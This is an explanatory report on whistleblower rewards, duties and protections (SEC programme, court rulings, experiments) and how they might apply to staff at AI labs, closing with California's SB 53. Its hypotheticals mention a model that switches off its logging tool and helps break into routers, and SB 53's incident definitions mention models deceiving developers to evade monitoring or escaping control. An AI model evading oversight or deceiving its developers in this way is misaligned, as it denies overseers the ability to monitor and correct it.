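To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects. Employees can qualify, but so can investors, competitors and analysts. Insiders made up 62% of recipients in the year to September 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

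The SEC normally pays the full 30% when the maximum award would be $5 million or less, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The agency may pay less to someone who gave little help, took part in the fraud, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

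If the SEC fines a company $10 million and collects all of it, a reporter who gets the full 30% receives $3 million. If the company can pay only $2 million, the reporter receives $600,000. In one 2025 case, the SEC paid nothing to a reporter who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time, because it had not collected any money when it made the award.

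The SEC rewards only voluntary reports, which complicates a model that combines a duty to report with a reward. It doesn't pay people who come forward only after it has asked them about the matter, or people who already had a legal duty to report to it. A duty to report to the regulator could therefore disqualify someone from a reward, though a duty to report to their employer would not.

Awards vary widely from year to year. The 2021 figures are from Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022), and the 2026 figures are from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

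| Year to 30 September | Awards to individuals | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 108 | $563 million | $5.2 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The programme has awarded more than $2.4 billion since 2011, but an employee deciding whether to report can't count on an award. In 2025 the SEC turned down 275 claimants, nearly six for every one it paid. It then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards recovered later in the year.

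The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The agency can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If false tips regularly led to fines, companies would gain little by obeying the law, since they might be fined anyway. False tips also use up staff time, and Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift through tips.

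### The dispute over reporting internally first

While the SEC was writing the programme's rules in 2010 and 2011, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked it to make employees report internally before they could claim an award. Companies had spent heavily on hotlines and compliance departments after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and they expected large rewards to lead employees to bypass them. The SEC refused because some companies have poor reporting systems and some employees have good reason to fear using them. Instead, it added incentives to report internally.

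The most important of these is the 120-day rule. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report. Suppose an accountant tells her compliance department about false sales figures on 1 March, and a colleague reports them to the SEC on 1 April. If the accountant sends the SEC the same information by 29 June, the SEC treats her as having reported on 1 March, before her colleague. She can go to the SEC sooner, but the rule gives her time to see what the company does first.

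If her internal report leads the company to investigate and pass its findings to the SEC, the SEC also credits her with those findings when it decides on an award, provided that she reported to the SEC in time as well. An internal report can therefore earn her more than a direct tip, because the company can search records she has never seen. The SEC may also raise her award percentage for using internal channels.

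In 2024, for example, the SEC awarded more than $37 million to an employee who kept reporting internally until the company investigated and turned itself in, after which the SEC opened its own case. Willkie (2024) describes a negative performance review and a "sharply lower bonus" after the internal reports. An employer can therefore take a report seriously and still punish the person who made it.

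Under the SEC's rules, compliance officers, internal auditors and outside accountants normally can't earn awards for what they learn through their work. Learning about misconduct is part of their job, and a company could hardly run an internal channel if the people who staffed it could sell its contents to the government. A similar exclusion applies to directors and executives when someone else tells them about misconduct or they hear of it through the company's compliance process.

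These people can qualify under three main exceptions. The first two apply if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The third applies once 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes a 2026 case in which the SEC applied one of these exceptions and presumed an award of the full 30%.

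An AI lab would need a similar rule for its safety officer, who would see every report and could take the best ones to a regulator for money. The 120-day wait would be far too long for a launch five weeks away, and an exception for financial harm would not clearly cover a model that helps users break into routers. The lab's rule would need a shorter wait and an exception for physical danger.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

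Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers but not the SEC about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, but in 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Act did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. An employee who reports only to the company therefore has no protection against retaliation under the Act.

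Somers's side had argued that this would defeat the purpose of encouraging people to speak up inside their companies. The Court relied on the definition in the statute and on Congress's aim of getting people to tell the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still protects internal reporters at listed companies, but its terms are less generous. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days, and can recover lost pay. Dodd-Frank lets an employee go straight to a federal court, usually within six years, and recover double the lost pay.

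Suppose a company dismisses an employee who earned $200,000 a year, and a court reinstates her two years later. She would receive $400,000 in back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley or $800,000 under Dodd-Frank, before interest and costs. An employee who plans to report internally can get Dodd-Frank's stronger protection by writing to the SEC first. Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) warned that the SEC's 2020 rule changes, which aligned its definition of a whistleblower with the ruling, could encourage people to go to the SEC first.

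A law for AI labs could easily repeat this mistake. If it required staff to report internally but borrowed a definition of "whistleblower" that covered only people who contact an agency, the engineer with the router would have to report to a safety officer but would have no protection from retaliation for doing so. The law therefore has to name the person who receives internal reports in both the clause that creates the duty and the clause that forbids retaliation.

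Protection also depends on enforcement. The SEC says that from the start of the programme to September 2024, it brought 32 cases against people or companies for obstructing reports to it, but only five for retaliation. Employees can sue for retaliation themselves, so the five cases don't measure how often it happened. Still, the two figures suggest that the agency has put more effort into stopping employers and others from obstructing reports than into punishing employers who retaliate.

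### Whether people still report internally

Most employees who won awards had already reported the problem internally or knew their employer was aware of it. Among recipients who were current or former employees, the share was nearly 83%, according to BCLP's *SEC Announces More than 20 Million in Whistleblower Awards*, written while the Supreme Court was considering the Somers case. Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, puts the share for 2021 at over 75% of insiders.

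Both figures include people who never reported internally but understood that their bosses already knew, so the share who reported internally is lower. They also leave out everyone whose company fixed the problem. They are still some evidence of how many people the money drew away from internal reporting.

Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud internally, their companies resolve 900 of the cases, and the other 100 employees go on to the SEC. If those 100 make up 75% of the insiders who go to the SEC, about 33 others went there directly. Even if all 33 would have reported internally without the reward, the internal channels lost about 3% of their reports. This estimate assumes that companies resolve most complaints, and that insiders who go directly to the SEC are as likely to win an award as those who report internally first. If companies resolved none of the 1,000 cases and all 1,000 employees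 went on to the SEC, the same 75% would mean about 333 direct reports, a loss of 25%.

The drop from 83% to 75% is weak evidence that the Supreme Court's ruling had an effect, because about 65 insiders received awards in 2021 and eight percentage points is about five people. Awards also tend to come years after the tip, so many of the 2021 recipients had probably reported before the ruling. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributed part of that year's rise in tips to the ruling. This is plausible, but the SEC also made two of its largest awards up to then that year, and the publicity may have attracted tips.

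In Iwasaki's model, a company takes an internal report seriously because the employee might go to the regulator, so a moderate external reward can even make internal reporting more worthwhile. This is consistent with the high share of SEC award winners who reported internally first, although that share can't show what they would have done if the SEC paid nothing.

Companies also seem to do better when staff use internal channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined records from the largest provider of corporate hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. The reports may not have caused the difference, because a well-run company may both invite reports and avoid trouble for other reasons. Still, the result makes it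 hard to treat a large number of reports as a sign of a badly behaved company. An AI lab with hardly any internal reports should probably worry more than one with many.

### What happened to firms and reporters

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, before Dodd-Frank. To see whether money encourages employees to report fraud, they compared health care with other industries. The US government buys much of the country's health care, and the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from suppliers who cheat it. Employees brought 41% of the health care frauds to light, compared with 14% in other industries.

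That is a large difference, though health care is unusual in other ways, and nurses and billing clerks may see more fraud than most workers do. The study also found that 82% of employees whose names became public said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost important parts of their job because they had reported fraud.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied Dodd-Frank itself in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies already faced a similar threat from state false-claims laws, because state pension funds owned their shares. For the others, the federal rewards were new, and Berger and Lee found that accounting fraud fell more among them. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of changes that affected all companies after the financial crisis, so this is better evidence than the SEC's totals. But the study concerns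 fraud that companies chose to commit, and a reward can't deter a model from developing a dangerous ability.

British financial regulators considered a similar programme and decided against it. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority visited their American counterparts and reported back in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note for Parliament. They found no evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of reports. They said that large payments went to a few people and did nothing to protect the rest. They also said that a programme would be expensive to run, might tempt people to let misconduct grow before reporting it, and could undermine the internal channels that they wanted banks to improve.

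In 2015 the two regulators chose to strengthen those channels without paying for reports. Large banks and insurers had to set up internal channels for concerns of all kinds, tell staff they could also go to the regulators, and appoint a senior director as "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee the system.

The 2014 case's point that few people benefit has held up better than the rest, since the SEC made 48 awards in a year with 27,000 tips. The claim that there was no evidence of an effect is out of date, given Berger and Lee's results, and even in 2014 it was hard to reconcile with the health care figures. The high share of award winners who had reported to their employer first also counts against the fear that rewards would weaken internal channels.

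Other British authorities have since moved towards paying for information. The competition regulator raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. The director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, called for paying whistleblowers in 2024. In 2025 the government announced that the tax authority would pay informants a share of the tax recovered in large cases, citing American and Canadian schemes as models.

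### Thirty cases for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker wanted to know what a reward office for AI should offer. They drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours per case on interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 items about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

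Money was a motive in eight cases (27%), even though a reward was rarely on offer. It could have been the sole motive in only one, that of Harry Markopolos, the outside analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Grudges played a part in at least a third of cases. Beri and Baker also cite a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to receive 15–25% of what the government recovered but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. These accounts may be biased, since people who have just won a large sum have some reason to describe their motives favourably.

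Half of the cases began with an external report, and at least 83% ended with one. Besides favouring famous successes, the sample includes many government bodies (43%), and intelligence is the most common field, so it is a poor match for the SEC's award winners. This may partly explain why fewer of these people reported internally first.

The sample also differs from AI labs in how much the whistleblowers knew. At least 90% of them understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80% of cases it was still going on. The researcher with three odd sessions in 400 doesn't know whether he has seen a fault or a danger. Beri and Baker suggest an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have enough to report, which would probably help him more than a promise of money.

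### Why a share of the fine suits AI poorly

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting sanction, possibly more than the SEC's 30%, because people at AI companies may give up very lucrative careers by reporting. This makes sense for the proposal's purpose, which is to uncover breaches of AI regulations. If a lab lied to a regulator about its tests, an employee could report the lie and receive a share of any fine. The SEC's programme could already pay someone who showed that an AI company had misled its investors about a dangerous model.

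Most dangerous findings involve no such breach. For the researcher whose expected cost of reporting was $110,000, a 30% share of a $10 million fine that had a 5% chance of being imposed would be worth $150,000 on average, enough to outweigh that cost. But if no law forbids a company to possess a model that switches off its logging tool, the company can't be fined for it and he would receive no award. Even where a law did apply, a fine of $900,000 would earn him no award because it falls below the $1 million threshold.

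Paying a percentage of the sanctions also rewards waiting. If the researcher reports the three sessions early and the lab fixes the model, nobody has broken a law and he gets nothing. If he waits until the lab has released the model and hidden the problem from a regulator, he might collect millions. The SEC's penalty for delay wouldn't stop him, because it applies to people who delay reporting a violation, and for most of that time there would be no violation to report.

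The size of the reward would also depend on how actively the government enforced the law. SEC cases in fiscal 2026 produced orders for $1.095 billion, according to the SEC (2026), and $235 million of that counted as already paid through a separate case. A change of priorities at the agency can shrink future awards even if employees see the same misconduct and face the same risks in reporting it. In AI, where few rules carry large fines, employees would find it even harder to predict what a report might be worth.

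How the SEC funds its awards may be more useful to AI labs than how it calculates them. It pays every award from a central fund of money collected through sanctions against violators, which held about $319 million in September 2025. The reporter's employer doesn't decide whether to pay. A fund for AI could pay fixed sums for dangerous findings that involve no lawbreaking, but without fines it would need another source of income, such as a yearly fee from each frontier developer.

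## Experiments on duties, fines and payments

In the fields described so far, reporting rules were usually introduced alongside other changes, so it is hard to tell how much the duty, the penalty or the money contributed. Experimenters can change one of these at a time. In most studies, a payment increases reporting. The clearest exception is that people may turn down money for a report that could get a colleague punished. In the one laboratory study that compared all three, a duty alone increased reporting, but by less than a payment or a fine for silence.

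### What employees say they would do

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, compared rewards, duties, penalties and legal protection in surveys of more than 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering fraud by their employer. Only the law in the story varied. It might protect people who reported, oblige them to report, fine them for silence, or pay them a high or low reward.

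Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, summarise Feldman and Lobel's main results. Participants were more willing to report fraud they thought was more serious. People with a strong moral motive answered much the same under every rule, while people with a weak moral motive were most willing to report when the law threatened a fine or offered a high reward. Feldman and Lobel also found that offering money sometimes led to less reporting.

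Crowding out could explain this. Suppose an employee values doing the right thing at $500 and reporting costs her the equivalent of $400 in time and awkwardness, so she reports without payment. If being offered money halves that $500 to $250, a $100 reward gives her a total benefit of $350 and she stays silent, while a $300 reward gives her $550 and she reports. On this view, small payments are the most likely to discourage reporting, as Schmolke and Utikal expected. But Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, cites research in which intermediate payments did the most damage, so it is unclear which sums a lab should avoid.

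Schmolke and Utikal considered the differences between the rules in the survey too small to settle policy. They also point to earlier research showing that people's stated willingness to report is only weakly related to whether they actually report. Another reason to doubt the participants' answers is that they predicted they would report more readily than their colleagues, and that their colleagues would report more readily than most people.

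Participants also thought that a high reward would motivate other people much more than a duty would. That prediction may deserve more weight than what they said about themselves, because Feldman describes experiments in which people predicted others' ethical behaviour quite accurately but overrated their own. But he also cites a study in which people overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood.

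### A reporting game with real money

Schmolke and Utikal avoided the problem of stated intentions by having 505 people play a game for money at a German university. They played in groups of five, and each started with 100 points, worth €5. One player could raise their own total and a second player's to 120 by cutting a third player's to 60, leaving the other two at 100. Three of the others learned of this choice and could pay 6 points to report it to the remaining player, who could then take points from the culprit. The instructions never used words such as "misconduct".

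All three players said in advance whether they would report, and the computer then carried out the decision of one player picked at random, so nobody could save the 6 points by relying on someone else to report. Some groups had no incentive to report, while others were offered a reward for reporting or faced a fine for silence. In the "command" version, players were told in the instructions that they were obliged to report, but they faced no penalty for disobeying.

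| Rule | All potential reporters | Those who gained from the misconduct | Those it didn't affect | Those who lost from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Command only | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

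The command raised reporting by 22 percentage points and cost nothing. Fines raised reporting more than rewards did, perhaps because people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Making the fine or reward five times larger had no clear effect on average, although more of the players who had gained from the misconduct reported it when the reward was larger. Each figure for a single type of player comes from only 15 to 18 people, so the rise in reporting among unaffected players under the command, from 18% to 41%, could be due to chance.

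The game makes fines look more effective than they are, because a player whose silence counted always had to pay. Outside the laboratory, silence often goes unnoticed, as the Danish government recognised. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, the 50-point fine would cost a silent player 5 points on average, less than the 6 points it cost to report. Rewards don't have this weakness, because the person claiming one comes forward. Schmolke and Utikal therefore favour rewards where silence is hard to detect, even though fines worked better in their experiment.

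Players who received the reports took an average of 66 points from the culprit when reporting was unpaid and 34 when reporters received the small reward, perhaps because they respected a paid report less. The larger reward had no clear effect of this kind, and each version had fewer than 20 recipients, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

### When the recipient profits from the problem

A second experiment by Schmolke and Utikal, with 364 people, varied how the misconduct affected the person who received the report. It had no rewards or fines for reporters. Recipients who had lost from the misconduct took an average of 73 points from the culprit, unaffected recipients took 62, and those who had gained took 8.

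Potential reporters partly foresaw this. Among players who had lost from the misconduct, 76% were willing to report to a recipient who had also lost, compared with 44% when the recipient was unaffected and 41% when the recipient had gained. The other players' willingness varied less, and those differences could be due to chance. But players were too optimistic about recipients who had gained, expecting them to take 45 points, nearly six times what those recipients actually took.

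The manager with a launch in five weeks is like a recipient who has gained, because he benefits if the logging problem stays small. In a survey that Schmolke and Utikal cite, Gao and colleagues found that people were more willing to report to a recipient outside the organisation. Both results support sending a lab's reports to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

Some internal channels are hard to use even for people who want to report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire (2023)* cites a field study by Soltes of almost 250 firms. In 20% of them, the person trying to report hit at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. A duty to report would achieve little at such a firm, and an employee whose attempt failed might reasonably conclude that nobody there wanted the report.

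### How payment backfired in Afghan schools

*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin 2021) describes the experiment closest to internal reporting in a real workplace. In 2018, callers working with Afghanistan's education ministry phoned 2,040 of its employees, mostly teachers, at 151 schools. They read each employee the names of ten colleagues and asked whether each colleague had been at work every day of the previous week. Some employees were eligible for a reward of 100 afghani in phone credit, about $1.30 or two hours' pay, for each colleague they reported absent.

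The callers also promised some employees that the ministry would never see the names, and told others that it might see them and punish the absentees. The table gives the share of employees who reported at least one absence.

| What might happen to the colleague | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Possible punishment | 15.2% | 10.5% |

Without payment, employees were more than twice as likely to report when the ministry might act, which suggests that many of them wanted the ministry to reduce absence. Payment nearly doubled reporting when a report could do no harm, but cut reporting by about a third when a colleague might suffer. The payment was the same in both cases, so the drop can't be explained simply by the amount being too small.

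In later interviews, 58% of those who gave an opinion thought it was right to report colleagues without payment, while 69% had reservations about doing so for a reward. Payment backfired only at schools where most staff opposed paid reporting. Fiorin concludes that employees objected to earning money by harming a colleague. This differs slightly from the usual crowding out, because employees may still have wanted to reduce absence, while the payment gave them a moral reason not to report.

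The payments did not appear to make the reports less accurate, even though reports did not require proof and employees could have earned money by naming people who had been at work. Colleagues who had been missing during unannounced inspections were about three times as likely to be named as those who had been present, and payment did not measurably weaken that link. This is better evidence than the bug bounties provide about how ordinary staff respond to a reward, although $1.30 is only a small incentive to lie.

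Three-quarters of employees thought they might face problems for reporting someone, even though the callers promised confidentiality. These employees were about eight percentage points less likely to report than the rest. That gap is larger than the effect of payment in either direction, but Fiorin did not assign fear at random, so employees who were afraid may have differed in other ways.

The experiment is a limited guide to reporting duties. Callers asked about named people, so employees didn't have to notice a problem and decide to raise it. Fiorin also chose schools with many absent staff and never gave the names to the ministry.

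### Rewards out of reach and rewards in public

A reward can also discourage reporting by people who don't expect to receive it. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, an experiment by Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and a co-author at Florida Atlantic University, found that financial incentives could reduce reporting in certain circumstances. According to the university, people who think the risks of reporting exceed the likely reward are much less likely to report than if they didn't know about a reward programme. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) links the study to crowding out, in which people who think of reporting as a way to earn money see less reason to report when they won't be paid.

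The university mentions minimum thresholds like the SEC's as a practical example. An AI lab that paid only for severe findings could have the same problem. The engineer with the router might look up the scale, decide that her finding fell just below the lowest paid level and not report it. A small payment for any report made in good faith would avoid the sharp cut-off but also encourage more trivial reports.

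Money could also reduce internal reporting by drawing employees to a regulator that pays, as American employers feared. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* treats this as a response to relative prices, which can happen even if employees' moral motive hasn't weakened. Paying for internal reports too would reduce this effect, but it could worsen crowding out, where payment weakens the moral motive.

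Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested in *Motivating Whistleblowers* whether financial rewards undermine the public approval that whistleblowers might otherwise receive. In their laboratory game, managers in three-person firms could break the law to enrich themselves and their employees at the expense of players representing the public. Reporting the manager automatically triggered a penalty. In some versions, reporting cost the employee money overall, and in others it earned a profit. Members of the public could sometimes send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and only some of them knew how much the manager's conduct had cost them.

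Rewards made reporting more likely and barely weakened the effect of expected approval. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm, but discouraged it when the public did not. At an AI lab, the relevant public would be colleagues, who may see a delayed launch and a smaller bonus but not the harm the delay prevented. A lab could therefore keep the reporter's name private until it has confirmed the finding and can explain why it mattered.

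The results from Afghanistan and the laboratories may differ because of who was being reported. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, employees reported a manager who had harmed the public, and in Schmolke and Utikal's, players reported strangers they would never deal with again. In Fiorin's study, Afghan teachers reported people they worked beside every day, often in small communities where everyone knew each other. Taking money to expose a powerful wrongdoer or a stranger may feel quite different from taking it to expose a colleague.

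In *Corporate Whistleblowers and Financial Incentives*, Tutton and Brand (2024) reviewed the theory, recent studies and the North American reward programmes, and found a sound basis for thinking that rewards can encourage reporting. They considered payments for reporting corporate misconduct to a regulator, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether employers should pay for internal reports.

General research on crowding out is harder to apply. Feldman describes a review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan which found that tangible rewards tend to reduce people's own motivation, and a reply by other psychologists arguing that rewards can reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged. Most of the original studies measured interest in a task, such as whether people kept doing it once payment stopped, and someone can lose interest in a task without losing a sense of duty. Underhill's *Money That Costs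 Too Much* describes a worry closer to the situation in AI labs, that payments may undermine professionalism. For example, a safety researcher who has always reported odd results as part of doing good work might start to consider which ones would earn a reward.

### Whether a duty works as a threat or as permission

A duty might increase reporting because people fear the penalty, or because it lets them report without seeming disloyal.

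The best evidence that a duty makes reporting look less disloyal comes from Feldman and Lobel's survey. According to Feldman, participants thought better of people who reported under the threat of a fine than of people who reported for a reward. He suggests that reporting for a reward looks opportunistic when loyalty is at stake, because the reward leaves people free to choose. Loyalty also mattered in an experiment by Waytz and colleagues, which Schmolke and Utikal describe. People were more willing to report when encouraged to value fairness than when encouraged to value loyalty.

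Neither study directly tested whether a duty removes the stigma of reporting. Players in Schmolke and Utikal's game were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so the command's effect probably came from a general habit of following rules. In a real workplace, protection from colleagues' disapproval could add to that effect, but these studies didn't measure by how much.

The law may also strengthen people's own motives. Feldman and Tom Tyler studied fair procedures for deciding pay and promotion. They found that these procedures did more to make employees see management as legitimate and follow workplace rules when employees believed the law required the procedures. If the same applied to reporting, a legal duty would influence employees more than the same sentence in a company handbook. But the study concerned procedures that benefit employees, and a duty that exposes them to punishment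 might be less welcome.

Penalties can backfire too. In a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, a daycare centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. They apparently treated the fine as a price that entitled them to be late. Feldman and Doron Teichman later found that people are more likely to see a payment as a price if it is certain, falls due before the act, or goes to the person harmed. A payment that goes to the government after the act, and that might not be imposed, looks more like a punishment.

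This suggests that an AI lab should not deduct a fixed amount from the bonus of anyone who misses a report, because some staff might see the deduction as a fee for avoiding an awkward conversation. A penalty that a regulator imposed after investigating why someone had kept quiet would be harder to see that way. The penalty should probably not be very large. In Feldman and Oren Perez's study of recycling, people who cared little about the environment recycled more when fines were high, but committed people recycled more when fines were low. A severe penalty might therefore persuade indifferent staff to report but make conscientious staff less likely to.

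### Protection and false reports

Protection from retaliation also increases reporting, but some of the additional reports are false. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found this in a laboratory game with employees, employers who might misbehave, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. The unfounded claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, so protection deterred misconduct less than intended. The crying-wolf problem in banking is similar, but there the extra reports come from fines.

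The 2017 version of the study, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, found more reports, both truthful and fraudulent, when protection was easy to obtain. The study was partly a response to critics who feared that unproductive employees would make false claims, presumably to become harder to dismiss. An AI researcher who expected a poor performance review could similarly file a vague warning about a model the week before. It would be hard to prove that the researcher didn't believe the warning, because honest warnings about models are often vague too.

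Denying protection to everyone whose report proves wrong would deter these claims, but it would also deter the researcher who found three odd sessions in 400 and can't yet know whether he is right. A detailed report form would be a better filter, because he could attach his transcripts, while someone inventing a concern would have more trouble providing evidence.

### How far the results apply to AI staff

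Most of these experiments involve a culprit, and many of the reporters wanted that person punished. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, 71% of the players harmed by the misconduct were willing to report it without an incentive. A dangerous finding may be nobody's fault and may not have hurt anyone yet, so the engineer with the router is more like an unaffected player. Only 18% of unaffected players were willing to report without an incentive, compared with 88% when offered the small reward.

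Paying for reports should be safer when no one is to blame. The teachers in Fiorin's study accepted money for reports that could not hurt anyone, and a report about a model's behaviour often won't lead to anyone's punishment. If a colleague did make a mistake, granting them immunity could remove much of the objection to paying the reporter, so immunity and rewards might work better together than either would alone.

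No study tested that combination. When Fiorin's callers ruled out punishment, they also ruled out any action by the ministry, and unpaid reporting was much lower. An AI lab could promise to fix the problem without punishing anyone. This might preserve the reporter's sense of purpose and remove the moral objection to payment. Fiorin's results make this plausible, but they can't show how many people would report.

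These experiments also used tiny sums. Reporting cost Schmolke and Utikal's players the equivalent of 30 cents, and the rewards were worth 50 cents or €2.50. For the researcher whose expected cost of reporting was $110,000, rewards in the same proportion to cost would be about $183,000 or $917,000. Few employers would pay that for an internal report, so making retaliation less likely still looks cheaper.

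High salaries could encourage or discourage reporting. Schmolke and Utikal cite an experiment by Stikeleather on theft from a company, in which better-paid employees were more likely to report and employers gained less by adding a reward. Butler and colleagues cite another, by Carpenter and colleagues, which found that sharing profits with staff may encourage them to report co-workers who shirk. In both cases the misconduct cost the employer money. An AI researcher's report, however, may lower the value of the researcher's own shares if it delays a product. Such a researcher resembles the players who had gained from the misconduct. Only 44% of those players would report for the small reward, compared with 87% under the small fine.

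Feldman argues that whistleblowing policy can focus on people with strong moral motives, because the authorities can learn of a fraud without every employee reporting it. This is less true at an AI lab. Only one engineer saw the router method, and the logging problem looked serious only if both teams reported it. A lab therefore also needs reports from staff with weaker moral motives, the group that fines and high rewards influenced most in Feldman and Lobel's survey.

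Players in Schmolke and Utikal's game also knew exactly what the culprit had done. Lab staff who see something odd in a transcript must first decide whether it matters, and a fine or reward may have little effect on someone who doesn't recognise a warning. A lab could test this by planting harmless but suspicious transcripts in its logs, giving teams different reporting rules and counting how many of the transcripts reach the safety officer. It would have to tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, because discovering one unannounced might make them less willing to report a real problem.

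## What AI laws now require: California's SB 53 and other rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the law that comes closest to requiring an internal reporting system at AI labs. It took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must run an anonymous channel for staff concerns, and companies must report serious incidents to the state. But the law neither requires employees to report anything nor rewards them for doing so.

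SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

### Who is protected, and for reporting what

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or punish them for doing so. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

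A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

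It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors.

Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 helps them indirectly, because any employee can now report a breach of its rules under that statute. Those rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbid them from misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

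How much this helps depends on what the company puts in its framework. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees, who can also report dangers. Everyone else has little to report if the framework is vague.

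An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater threat.

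### The internal channel and the deadlines

California's SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The law also sets deadlines for handling these reports and for giving information to the state, mainly through its Office of Emergency Services.

| What the company must do | Which developers | Deadline | Can the state seek a fine of up to $1 million? |
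|---|---|---|---|
| Update the person who made an anonymous report | Large | Monthly | No |
| Share staff reports and its responses with officers and directors | Large | At least quarterly | No |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | All | 15 days after discovery | Only from large developers |
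| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | 24 hours after discovery | Only from large developers |

Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Only the attorney general can seek the law's $1 million fine. The violations it covers include misleading statements and breaches of the company's own framework, but not failure to run the internal reporting channel. A company that described its channel in its framework could still be fined for not running it, because large developers must comply with their frameworks.

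The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

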